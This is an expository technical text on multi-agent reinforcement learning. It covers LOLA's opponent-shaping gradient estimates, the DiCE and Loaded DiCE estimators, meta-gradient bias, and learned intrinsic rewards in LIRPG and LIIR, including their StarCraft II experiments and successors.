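Foerster and colleagues use this estimator for LOLA. The agents play a batch of episodes, and the estimate is the average over those episodes of agent 2's return multiplied by the two scores. The derivation makes no approximations, so the estimate is exact in expectation.

A reward cannot depend on actions that come after it, so products that involve later scores average to zero and only add noise. Leaving them out gives the version that LOLA uses in practice:

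$$\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\,S^1_t\,(S^2_t)^{\top}\Big],$$

where $S^i_t$ is the sum of agent $i$'s scores up to and including step $t$.

The estimate is still noisy. Suppose both agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, regardless of past play, and each has a single parameter, its log-odds of cooperating. Each action then has a score of +½ or −½, and $S^1_t$ and $S^2_t$ are independent random walks. The average reward of −1.5 contributes nothing to the true mixed derivative, but it adds noise to every sampled episode because it is multiplied by the product of the two walks. The typical size of that product grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An ordinary policy gradient contains only one walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.96, the noise from a single round's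 reward peaks in round 24 at about nine times its first-round level, compared with a peak of only 2.2 times in the ordinary policy gradient.

The full LOLA update also multiplies this matrix by an estimate of $\nabla_2V^1$. If both estimates come from the same batch, their errors are correlated, and the average of the product differs from the product of the averages. The update can therefore be biased even though the estimate of the mixed derivative is exact in expectation. This bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, so it is small in large batches.

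### What LOLA learned from samples

Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, keeping the policies fixed within each batch, and trained a critic for each agent to reduce the variance. They then repeated their two matrix-game experiments with sampled gradients:

| Sampled gradients, 50 runs | Naive pair | LOLA pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat play | 20.0% | 66.4% |
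| Prisoner's dilemma: return per round | −1.98 | −1.17 |
| Matching pennies: Nash play | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of return | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The first row gives the probability of playing tit-for-tat, not the share of runs that ended in it. With exact gradients, the LOLA pair reached 81.0% and a return of −1.06. Sampling therefore reduced LOLA's advantage over naive learning in the prisoner's dilemma by about an eighth. It also made the return less predictable, raising its standard deviation from 0.19 to 0.34.

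The Coin Game is a harder test because each act of cooperation or defection takes several moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that holds one coin at a time, randomly red or blue. An agent collects the coin by moving onto it, and a new one appears somewhere else. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When both agents collect every coin they can reach, half the coins they take are the other agent's colour and the expected score is zero. The policies were recurrent neural networks, and no exact formula for their return was available.

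Naive learners collected coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the same figure, and its plot uses 30 training runs instead of the original paper's 10. If a share $q$ of the coins go to the agent of the matching colour, each coin adds $2q-1$ points to the joint score on average, so at 80% the agents together get 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1. This is good evidence of cooperation but weaker evidence of reciprocity, because the share doesn't show whether an agent would retaliate against a partner that took the wrong coins.

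### When agent 1 has to guess agent 2's parameters

So far agent 1 has had access to agent 2's true parameters. A rival is unlikely to hand these over, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which agent 1 infers them from behaviour. It picks the parameters that make agent 2's observed actions most likely,

$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta^2}(a^2_t\mid s_t),$$

and uses $\hat\theta^2$ wherever the update calls for $\theta^2$. Because agent 2 keeps learning, agent 1 keeps refitting its model to the most recent play. The rest of what LOLA has to know about the opponent remains an assumption.

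With inferred parameters, the own-colour share in the Coin Game fell from 80% to about 60%. By the formula above, this cuts the joint gain per coin by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2. Training was also less stable.

Part of the reason is sampling error. A model of the opponent fitted to a limited number of actions varies from batch to batch, which adds variance to the gradient. The model also lags behind an opponent that is still learning, and there is little data to fit it in situations the opponent rarely meets. These errors may not cancel on average, so they can also add bias.

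Neural networks bring a further problem, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Foerster and colleagues give the example of permuting a network's hidden units, which is harmless on its own because the gradient is permuted in the same way. But in a network with rectified linear units, one can also multiply the weights into a unit by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten without changing any action probability, and the gradient step from these rescaled weights leads to a different policy. Agent 1 can therefore predict all of agent 2's current actions perfectly and still be wrong about its next learning step.

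### How ordinary code loses the shaping term

Deep-learning libraries compute derivatives automatically by applying the chain rule to whatever formula the programmer writes. This works badly for sampled returns. Once an episode is over, its return is just a number, and the library has no record that other parameters would have made other actions likely. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a formula written so that its derivative is the policy gradient. For agent 2 it is

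$$L^2=\hat R^2\sum_t\log\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t),$$

where the hat marks the return as a fixed number. One differentiation with respect to $\theta^2$ gives $\hat R^2S^2$, as it should. But differentiating that with respect to $\theta^1$ gives zero, because neither factor contains $\theta^1$ as far as the library can tell. The shaping term disappears without an error message, and a programmer who set out to write exact LOLA ends up with look-ahead.

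Differentiating the surrogate twice with respect to a single agent's parameters also gives the wrong second derivative. The correct expression is $\mathbb{E}[R\,(\nabla S+SS^{\top})]$, but the surrogate gives only the part with $\nabla S$. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) point out in *DiCE* that this error occurred in MAML, a meta-learning method that trains a policy's initial parameters so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task.

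One could instead build a new surrogate loss from each derivative before differentiating again, but this is laborious and can still fail. The DiCE paper gives an example of failure with a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$ and pays $1-\theta$ for heads and $1+\theta$ for tails. The expected payoff is $1+\theta-2\theta^2$, so its second derivative is −4. The repeated surrogate gives −2 because it treats the payoff as a constant, ignoring its dependence on $\theta$. Newton's method chooses its step by dividing the first derivative by the second. With the correct second derivative, it would reach the best value of $\theta$, ¼, in one step. With −2, every step is twice as long as it should be, and the method alternates between $\theta$ and $\tfrac12-\theta$ forever.

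The coin's payoff depends directly on $\theta$, as any payoff does when an algorithm adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. If the payoff has no such direct dependence, the repeated surrogate gives correct second derivatives but incorrect ones from the third onwards.

### The magic box

DiCE solves this with one operator, which its inventors call the magic box. Take all the actions that could have influenced the reward at step $t$, and add up their log-probabilities:

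$$\ell_t=\sum_{l\le t}\big[\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)+\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\big],\qquad \square_t=\exp\big(\ell_t-\mathrm{sg}(\ell_t)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation, which blocks differentiation without changing a value. The exponent is always zero, so the box always has the value 1, and multiplying a reward by it changes nothing. Its derivative, though, is

$$\nabla\square_t=\square_t\,\nabla\ell_t,$$

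which is the score. (The box is also an importance ratio between a policy and a frozen copy of itself.)

The programmer multiplies each reward in the return by a box, $\sum_t\gamma^t\square_t\,r^2_t$, and the library differentiates the result, so no one has to derive the estimator by hand. The first derivative, with respect to $\theta^2$, multiplies each reward by $S^2_t$, which gives the policy gradient. The box is still there, so the next derivative, with respect to $\theta^1$, multiplies each reward by $S^1_t$ as well. This gives LOLA's estimator, $\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\,S^1_t(S^2_t)^{\top}$. The box remains after every differentiation, and the proof that DiCE is correct at every order is an induction on this fact.

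Foerster and colleagues compared DiCE's estimates with exact derivatives in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives.

The same paper also introduces LOLA-DiCE, a version of LOLA that uses DiCE and needs no Taylor expansion. Agent 1 copies agent 2's parameters and simulates a batch of episodes against the copy. It then moves the copy along the gradient of agent 2's boxed return, keeping track of how this step depends on agent 1's parameters. Finally, it simulates a second batch against the updated copy and differentiates its own boxed return, both directly and through the copy's step. The copy can take several steps before the second batch. The method requires a simulator because the second batch uses a policy that the real opponent has not adopted yet.

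LOLA-DiCE learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with batches of 64 episodes of 150 rounds each. The original sampled LOLA did not learn stably with batches that small and had needed about 4,000 episodes.

The original estimator of the mixed derivative was already correct on average, so DiCE's correct derivatives don't explain this improvement. It must come from something else that changed, such as the baseline, the step sizes, the separate batch for the outer gradient or the missing Taylor expansion. The experiment, which used five runs per method, doesn't isolate the effects of these changes. DiCE clearly provides convenience and protection against an error that is easy to make and hard to notice.

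### Reducing the noise

Correct derivatives can still be too noisy to use. The original DiCE objective includes a term $(1-\square(a_t))\,b_t$ for each step, where $b_t$ is a baseline and the box holds only the actions of step $t$. The term equals zero, and its first derivative subtracts the baseline in the usual way. Its second derivative contains only products of scores from the same step, so it doesn't reduce the noise from products of scores from different steps, which is most of the noise. *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) counts this as one of two critical drawbacks of the method. The other is that DiCE multiplies its boxes by sampled rewards, so it can't use a critic's estimates.

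Their solution starts from the identity $r_t=R_t-\gamma R_{t+1}$, where $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. Substituting this into the DiCE objective and collecting the terms for each $R_t$ gives a sum in which a difference of two boxes multiplies each return. One box includes the actions of step $t$ and the other stops just before them. The return can then give way to the advantage, without changing the derivatives on average:

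$$J=\sum_t\gamma^t\,(\square_t-\square_{t-1})\,A_t.$$

Taking the difference removes every product of scores that doesn't involve step $t$. In the hundredth round, 199 of the 10,000 products remain. The advantage also subtracts the average return, which removes the constant −1.5 that caused so much noise in the prisoner's dilemma example.

When the critic is imperfect, the choice of advantage estimate trades bias against variance. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard family of estimates that sums one-step advantage estimates from the current step onward, weighting the one $k$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\tau)^k$. The estimate at $\tau=1$ uses sampled rewards, so it is unbiased but noisy, while the estimate at $\tau=0$ uses a single reward and relies on the critic for the rest.

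A second setting, $\lambda$, reduces the weight of earlier actions in the second and higher derivatives without changing the first. Every product has full weight at $\lambda=1$, while only products from the same step remain at $\lambda=0$, where the method resembles the earlier low-variance curvature (LVC) estimator by Rothfuss and colleagues.

In small random problems with five states and known answers, Loaded DiCE with an exact critic needed far fewer samples than DiCE to estimate derivatives up to the third order. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the critic, lowering $\tau$ reduced the variance and raised the bias at every order. They also tested the method with MAML on two simulated running tasks. Setting $\lambda=1$ was too noisy in both, and a small but non-zero $\lambda$ noticeably sped up learning in one.

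That last result does not automatically apply to LOLA. LOLA learns reciprocity from products of scores in different rounds, because agent 1 responds to a move one round later. In the previous section's simplified prisoner's dilemma, where agent 2 cooperates with the same probability in every round, discounting the past multiplies the whole shaping term by exactly $\lambda$. The term is therefore zero at $\lambda=0$, however many episodes the agents play.

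### The bias from a noisy inner step

A method like LOLA-DiCE is biased in another way even with perfect derivative estimators. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats LOLA, MAML and reward learning as cases of one scheme, in which an inner learner takes $K$ gradient steps and an outer learner differentiates through them. The paper identifies two biases. The first, compositional bias, comes from putting a noisy inner update into a nonlinear outer objective.

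Suppose the outer gradient depends on agent 2's updated parameter $y$ through $y^2$, and the true learning step leads to $y=1$. Agent 1 estimates that step from samples, which gives $y=0.5$ half the time and $y=1.5$ the other half. Its estimate of $y$ is right on average, but its estimate of $y^2$ averages 1.25 instead of 1. More episodes in the outer batch won't remove this error, because it comes from the inner batch. This doesn't contradict the proof for DiCE, which covers derivatives at given parameters, not at estimated ones.

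Liu and colleagues bound the error by

$$C\,\big[(1+\alpha c)^K-1\big]\,\frac{\sigma}{c\,\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes behind each inner step, $\sigma$ the noise of the inner gradient, $\alpha$ the inner step size, and $C$ and $c$ constants that depend on how sharply the objectives bend. For small steps this is roughly proportional to $K\alpha$. (The paper's abstract has $K\alpha^K$, which doesn't match.) More inner steps compound the error. If $\alpha c=0.1$, the bracket is 0.1 for one step, 0.61 for five and 1.59 for ten.

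The bound overstates the number of samples needed because it limits the average size of the error, including random errors that cancel over many updates. With one inner step and a smooth objective, the bias that remains shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt N$.

Liu and colleagues measure bias on the assumption that the opponent follows its exact expected gradient, but they leave open whether this is the right target for LOLA. A real opponent usually learns from samples too, so its next step is noisy, and averaging over the possible steps may give a more accurate gradient. But agent 1 should then also account for how its policy affects which samples agent 2 learns from, which adds another high-variance term to the gradient.

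Their experiments with LOLA-DiCE in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, averaged over ten runs, show that the quality of both the inner estimate and the outer gradient matters. LOLA-DiCE failed to learn cooperation with 128 episodes for the inner step but succeeded with 1,024. In the DiCE paper, 64 episodes had been enough. The results most likely differ because the necessary batch size depends heavily on other settings.

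A larger inner batch improves both the predicted step and its derivatives, so this comparison can't show which was the problem. Liu and colleagues separated the two with a stop-gradient, taking the value of the predicted step from one estimate and its derivatives from another. Performance improved when only the value came from more samples or from the exact formula. This is better evidence that errors in the predicted step hurt performance, although an exact step removes random error as well as bias. Reusing episodes from earlier updates, reweighted by importance ratios, also helped.

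### The bias from repeated inner steps

The second bias concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to the inner learner's own parameters. Let $x$ be whatever the outer learner controls, and $\theta_i$ the inner parameters after $i$ steps. If $M_i$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives at $\theta_i$ and $H_i$ the Hessian there, the effect of $x$ on the final parameters is

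$$\frac{\partial\theta_K}{\partial x}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(I+\alpha H_{K-1})\cdots(I+\alpha H_{i+1})\,M_i.$$

A change in $x$ alters step $i$ through $M_i$, and each later step propagates that change through its Hessian. With a single inner step, there are no later steps, so the Hessian does not appear.

This makes learned rewards easier to handle than opponents. When $x$ is a reward function, it appears explicitly in the formula for the inner gradient, and changing it doesn't change the probabilities of the actions in the inner batch. The ordinary surrogate loss therefore gives the right mixed derivative. Liu and colleagues call one-step methods of this type "coincidentally" unbiased. In LOLA, $x$ is a policy that helped generate the batch, and the same loss gives a mixed derivative of zero.

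With two or more inner steps, reward learning also needs the Hessian, and the surrogate loss omits the $SS^{\top}$ part of it. Liu and colleagues tested this on LIRPG, the single-agent method for learning intrinsic rewards that LIIR builds on. They used random problems with 20 states and five actions, small enough to calculate the exact meta-gradient, and measured how closely the direction of each estimate matched it. With one inner step, ordinary automatic differentiation did about as well as LVC. With five, its estimates were poor, while LVC's were still fairly accurate. Larger samples and fewer inner steps improved both.

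In MAML, the outer learner controls the inner learner's starting parameters, so the Hessian matters from the first step. With ordinary differentiation, the estimates came close to the true direction only when the exact Hessian replaced the estimated one. Collecting more episodes did not make up for using the estimated Hessian. When the outer gradient was also estimated from samples, making that gradient exact helped more than correcting either bias.

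Liu and colleagues also ran tests on Atari games, using a method that learns its own discount factor through three inner steps. Replacing the ordinary Hessian estimate with LVC substantially improved the scores. With the ordinary estimate, the method could do worse than a plain actor-critic that did not learn a discount factor.

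## How do LIIR and related methods add a learned reward above the actor and critic?

A learned reward is easier to differentiate through than an opponent's policy. LIIR takes the idea of a learned reward from LIRPG, a single-agent method that Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) built on ordinary actor-critic learning in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. A LIRPG agent has two rewards. The extrinsic reward comes from the environment and defines the task. The intrinsic reward is the output of a neural network and is used only to improve the agent's training.

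When a game gives a reward only at the end, an agent trained by policy gradient needs many episodes to learn which of several hundred actions led to it. An extra reward right after each useful action would speed this up. LIRPG, by Zheng and colleagues, starts from a 2010 framework for choosing such an added, or intrinsic, reward. In that framework, the best intrinsic reward is the one that leads a particular agent, with its limited memory, data and computing power, to the highest extrinsic return, which is the total reward from the task itself. Earlier researchers had found such rewards by exhaustive search, or by gradient ascent for agents that plan ahead with a model of the environment. LIRPG was the first practical version for agents that learn by policy gradient.

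### The single-agent method

Each round of LIRPG has two steps. The policy climbs a weighted sum of both rewards, and then the reward network climbs the extrinsic return alone. Let $\eta$ be the parameters of the reward network (in the LOLA formulas it was a step size) and $\lambda$ the weight on the intrinsic reward. From one episode, the policy step is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad G_t=\sum_{l\ge t}\gamma^{\,l-t}\big(r_l+\lambda\,r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_l,a_l)\big).$$

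The reward network is then judged by $J(\theta')$, the extrinsic return of the updated policy. Since $J$ contains no intrinsic reward, $\eta$ can affect it only through $\theta'$, and the chain rule has a single term:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J,\qquad \frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\lambda\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{l\ge t}\gamma^{\,l-t}\,\nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_l,a_l)\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

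The second expression is a mixed second derivative, but computing it requires only first derivatives. The intrinsic reward only multiplies the score $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is evaluated at the old parameters and so doesn't depend on $\eta$. Differentiating with respect to $\eta$ therefore gives the product of the score and the derivative of the intrinsic reward, both of which ordinary software can compute. The factor $\nabla_{\theta'}J$ is a policy gradient at the new parameters. Estimating it would normally require a new episode, but LIRPG reuses the old one and corrects for the mismatch with an importance ratio.

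It helps to ask what the outer update teaches the reward network. For a small step,

$$J(\theta')\approx J(\theta)+\alpha\,\nabla J^{\top}\big(\nabla J+\lambda\nabla J^{\text{in}}\big),$$

where $J^{\text{in}}$ is the return in intrinsic reward. The network is pushed towards rewards whose gradient points the same way as the extrinsic gradient. With exact gradients and tiny steps this would achieve very little, because $\nabla J$ is already the steepest direction and the intrinsic reward could only lengthen the step. Any real gain has to come from noise and delay. The reward network combines evidence from many past batches about which actions pay off, and the policy gets the benefit immediately after each action, without waiting for the extrinsic reward to arrive.

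Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, running each game five times for 50 million steps. It beat the same actor-critic algorithm without intrinsic rewards on all 15, by more than 10% on nine. They also compared it with giving the agent a small constant bonus for every step it survives, which did better than LIRPG only on Space Invaders and Asterix.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four of another setting and plotted the best result, while the plain agent ran with its default settings. The best of 24 noisy results would tend to beat a single result even if the intrinsic reward had no effect.

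Their experiments with simulated robots are more convincing, because they used the same settings for every task. They made the extrinsic reward sparse by accumulating it and delivering the total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. With a delay of 20 steps, averaged over ten runs, LIRPG clearly improved on the plain agent in four of five tasks and did worse in the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. They also trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, which worked about as well as using both rewards in three of the five tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. Because the policy never received the extrinsic reward in these runs, the reward network must have captured much of what the task required. The results fit the idea that learned rewards help most when extrinsic rewards are delayed.

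LIRPG is also attractive because it is general. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* points out that the method assumes nothing about the underlying problem and works alongside other exploration strategies.

### One reward network per agent

A second reason to add rewards in a team is that when every agent receives the same team reward, useful and idle agents get identical feedback. Du and colleagues designed LIIR to give each agent its own feedback, hoping the agents would learn different roles. Earlier methods either added hand-designed rewards or trained a centralised critic to divide up the credit, and LIIR combines the two approaches.

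LIIR gives every agent $i$ an intrinsic reward function with parameters $\eta_i$. Agent $i$ then trains on the team reward plus its own weighted intrinsic reward:

$$r^{\text{proxy}}_i=r+\lambda\,r^{\text{in}}_{\eta_i}(o_i,a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observes. Its proxy critic, $\hat V_i$, predicts the discounted sum of this reward. In the one-step form, the resulting proxy advantage is

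$$A^{\text{proxy}}_i=r+\lambda\,r^{\text{in}}_{\eta_i}(o_i,a_i)+\gamma\hat V_i(o_i')-\hat V_i(o_i).$$

The actor takes an ordinary policy-gradient step with this advantage:

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\alpha\,A^{\text{proxy}}_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i).$$

The reward parameters then move in whichever direction would have made that step better for the team:

$$\eta_i\leftarrow\eta_i+\beta\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_i'}{\partial\eta_i}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J^{\text{team}}}{\partial\theta_i'}.$$

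A second, centralised critic supplies the gradient of the team return. It predicts team reward only and can see information that no single agent has. The other factor follows directly from the actor's step, since $\eta_i$ appears there only inside the proxy advantage:

$$\frac{\partial\theta_i'}{\partial\eta_i}=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,\big(\nabla_{\eta_i}A^{\text{proxy}}_i\big)^{\!\top}=\alpha\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,\big(\nabla_{\eta_i}r^{\text{in}}_{\eta_i}(o_i,a_i)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

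As in LIRPG, this is a score multiplied by the gradient of a reward, with no second derivative of the policy. The last equality treats the proxy critic as fixed, although a new intrinsic reward does change the critic's predictions once the critic has trained on it. The one-step formula therefore counts only an intrinsic reward's effect on the action just taken. LIRPG uses whole returns, so it also counts the reward's effect on earlier actions.

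LIIR adds a level to actor-critic, with a reward function above each actor and its critic. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the intrinsic rewards change how credit is distributed but not what is optimised.

The outer objective is the team return, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents reach an optimum of it. Training converges when the actor's gradient for the combined reward and the meta-gradient for $\eta_i$ are both zero. A zero meta-gradient implies a zero team gradient only if the reward network can move the policy in any direction. If the network can reward just one kind of behaviour, the actors may stop at a point where the team return could still improve. Potential-based added rewards provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a learned reward network isn't restricted to that form.

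### One update in numbers

Suppose an agent chooses between attacking and holding back, and its only policy parameter is $\theta$, the log-odds of attacking. Its intrinsic reward is $\eta$ for an attack and 0 otherwise. Both parameters start at 0, so the agent initially attacks half the time. In one sample it attacks, and the team does 2 points better than expected.

Du and colleagues set $\alpha=\beta=5\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda=0.01$ in their experiments. With those values, the update goes as follows:

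1. The score of an attack is ½, and the proxy advantage is 2 because the intrinsic reward is still zero. The actor moves to $\theta'=5\times10^{-4}\times\tfrac12\times2=0.0005$, which raises the probability of attacking to 0.500125.
2. A larger $\eta$ would have made this step longer. The derivative $\partial\theta'/\partial\eta$ is $\alpha\lambda\times\tfrac12=2.5\times10^{-6}$.
3. At the new parameters, the team return rises by very nearly 1 per unit of $\theta'$ (a score of about ½ times an advantage of 2).
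4. The reward parameter therefore moves by $\beta\times2.5\times10^{-6}\times1=1.25\times10^{-9}$.

The update goes in a sensible direction, since the agent will now get a bonus for attacking, but it is too small. The factor $\alpha\lambda$ is five millionths, so after a million identical updates $\eta$ would be only 0.00125. The policy would receive $\lambda$ times that, about a hundred-thousandth of a point, compared with a team advantage of 2. With plain gradient ascent and these settings, LIIR would be indistinguishable from an actor-critic with no intrinsic reward.

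The choice of optimiser can offset these very small gradients. RMSProp, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, so a factor that shrinks every gradient equally mostly cancels. Zheng and colleagues used a constant of $10^{-5}$ on Atari. With that value, each step in the example settles at about $10^{-4}$, which is 80,000 times larger than the plain step, if the software adds the constant after taking the square root, as PyTorch does. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in MARL*, Du released PyTorch code for LIIR that builds on PyMARL, a library whose standard learners use RMSProp. In a reimplementation with ordinary gradient steps, the reward network would probably stay almost where it started.

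The weight $\lambda$ also limits how much the intrinsic reward can affect the actor. If the intrinsic reward lies between −1 and 1, as it does in LIRPG, then $\lambda=0.01$ caps its contribution at 0.01 per step in either direction. Du and colleagues reported that other values of $\lambda$ gave similar results. This may mean that the method is robust to the choice of $\lambda$, or that the intrinsic reward doesn't matter much. A comparison with $\lambda=0$ would help to tell which, because it removes only the intrinsic reward.

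### Whose learning step?

LIIR differentiates through each agent's own update, so it has no LOLA-style shaping term. Each actor is still a naive learner with respect to its teammates, although it trains on a more informative reward.

LIIR's learned reward can help with the moving-target problem by correcting agents after they overshoot. In the team game where two numbers should add up to 1, naive agents with a step size of ½ both jump from 0 to 1. Suppose each agent's intrinsic reward is $-\eta_ix_i$, a learned penalty on large numbers. After the joint overshoot, the team would be better off if agent 1's number were smaller, so the outer gradient raises agent 1's penalty and shortens its next upward step. This works only if LIIR measures the outer gradient with both updated policies. Against agent 2's old choice of 0, agent 1's move to 1 gives the correct total, so there is nothing to correct.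 A LOLA agent would instead predict agent 2's move before making its own.

The phrase "own update" needs some care, because the agents in the LIIR experiments shared their policy parameters. A single network chose every agent's actions, and the agents behaved differently only because they received different observations. In that case there is one common step, $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\sum_iA_i^{\text{proxy}}S_i$, with $S_i$ as agent $i$'s score. Agent $i$'s intrinsic reward helps to determine this step, and every agent then acts on the result. The complete meta-gradient for one sample is

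$$\alpha\lambda\,\nabla_{\eta_i}r^{\text{in}}_i\;\sum_j\big(S_i^{\top}S_j'\big)\,A^{\text{team}},$$

where $S_j'$ is agent $j$'s score at the new parameters and $A^{\text{team}}$ is the team advantage. With separate networks, only the term $j=i$ survives. With a shared network, the others measure how far a lesson for agent $i$ spills over to its teammates, and they are large when the agents see similar things.

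Sharing parameters also limits what individual rewards can do. If two agents have identical observations, and one is rewarded for attacking while the other is penalised equally for it, the two rewards push the shared parameters in opposite directions and cancel out on average. Individual rewards can produce different roles only to the extent that the network's inputs distinguish the agents. Although one agent's reward affects another's policy through the shared network, LIIR isn't opponent shaping, because it never treats a teammate as a separate learner whose update it predicts.

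### Battles in StarCraft II

Du and colleagues tested LIIR on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The agents on a side share a reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. Two of the four maps, 3M and 8M, have three and eight marines on each side, respectively. The other two, 2S3Z and 3S5Z, mix Stalkers (long-range units) with Zealots (close-range units).

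The LIIR paper compares its method with five well-known ones. Independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic train each agent on the team reward as if it were alone. Central-V gives the actors a centralised critic. COMA also uses a centralised critic, and compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of its alternatives, holding the teammates' actions fixed. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team.

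LIIR outperformed these methods, according to the summary assessment NeurIPS (2019) gave when accepting the paper. Du and colleagues thought that 3S5Z was the hardest of the four maps and that LIIR could do much better there because the agents had more reason to act differently from one another. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Without the intrinsic reward, LIIR is an ordinary actor-critic trained on the team reward, so the comparisons with independent actor-critic and Central-V suggest that the intrinsic reward helps. They don't isolate its effect, because the methods also use their critics differently.

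NeurIPS (2019) published reports from three reviewers, who liked the results but were less impressed by the originality. Two called LIIR a straightforward extension or application of LIRPG, and one suggested that it simply ran LIRPG once for each agent. The equations largely support this view. Du and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that LIRPG had inspired the technical part. But they argued that the individual rewards and proxy critics were new to multi-agent learning, and that linking each agent's private reward to a team return takes more than copying the single-agent formula. The centralised critic is the main substantive addition, because it lets the outer update use information that the actors lack.

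A more damaging question came from a reviewer who noticed that many of the learned reward curves overlapped, and asked whether the agents might be learning similar rewards and therefore similar behaviour. Du and colleagues answered that most of the agents may have similar observations, so similar rewards are to be expected. This is a fair defence of the rewards, but it weakens the original motivation for giving each agent its own reward. If agents in similar situations get similar rewards, LIIR is producing a common reward that depends on the situation, and the diversity comes from differences between situations.

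They also offered new evidence that the rewards made sense. From 100 test episodes, they collected the intrinsic rewards for attacking when a unit had less than half its health, and compared them with the unit's health. The average cosine similarity was 0.55 on 2S3Z and 0.67 on 3M, which they took to mean that weaker units got lower rewards for attacking. Cosine similarity can't establish this because it doesn't subtract the averages. If health were spread evenly between zero and one half, a constant positive reward that ignored health would score 0.87. An ordinary correlation would have been more informative.

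Their other new experiment, a game called 1D Pursuit, is easier to interpret. Two agents start at integers $x$ and $y$, and at each step can add 1, subtract 1 or stay put. The team reward is inversely proportional to $|z-x|+|z-y|$, the agents' combined distance from a target $z$. Over 100 episodes, the intrinsic rewards for moves towards the target had a visibly different distribution from those for moves away from it. Each reward network had learned which of its own agent's moves helped, even though the agents received only a joint reward. NeurIPS singled out this experiment as helping to explain what the agents learn. The game is an easy case, though, because one agent's best move never depends on what the other does. The experiment therefore shows that LIIR can assign credit, but it can't show that the learned rewards help agents to coordinate.

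### Later comparisons and successors

LIIR soon became a standard baseline, and later papers usually report beating it. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) compared its own method with LIIR and five others on four StarCraft II maps, and its method performed best on all four maps. It classed 2S3Z, one of LIIR's original maps, as easy; the other three were harder, including one in which five marines face six. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes LIIR as performing well in several domains but often doing worse than newer methods.

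Most of these comparisons come from researchers introducing a new method, who have more reason to tune their own algorithm than someone else's. The same problem applies to the comparisons in which LIIR originally did best. The results are still consistent enough to conclude that LIIR is no longer among the strongest choices for these games. They are only weak evidence about whether the meta-gradient is the reason, because newer methods also benefit from better actor-critic algorithms and different network designs.

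Some successors keep the individual rewards and change how the agents use them. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) generates each agent's reward with an attention network, which learns how to weight different parts of its input. It replaces the fixed sum $r+\lambda r^{\text{in}}$ with a second network that combines the two rewards non-linearly, so the influence of the intrinsic reward can vary with the situation. In experiments on StarCraft II, AIIR-MIX performed better than the methods it was compared with, and tests with parts of it removed supported both changes. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses human expertise in learning individual rewards, and describes this as especially important when extrinsic rewards are sparse.

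Others object that LIIR's rewards are hard to interpret. *DCIR* (2023), which used LIIR's experimental settings for its own StarCraft II tests, describes them as having no specific practical meaning. This is a natural result of the outer objective, which measures how useful the rewards are in the next update, not whether a person could understand them.

In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) respond most directly to the problem of overlapping rewards. Their method, CoDiCon, uses a central network to rank the agents and give each a different intrinsic reward at every step, on the theory that moderate competition improves group decisions. They also argue that unrestricted rewards like LIIR's leave too large a space to search, which makes it easier to get stuck in a local optimum.

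CoDiCon updates the ranking network twice in each round. The first update pulls the rewards towards a fixed sequence of numbers and pushes them away from their average. The sequence is chosen at random before training, with 20% positive and 80% negative values. The second update applies the chain rule as in LIIR, through each agent's policy step to the team return. Mai and colleagues use separate policy parameters for each agent, so opposing rewards no longer cancel out in a shared network.

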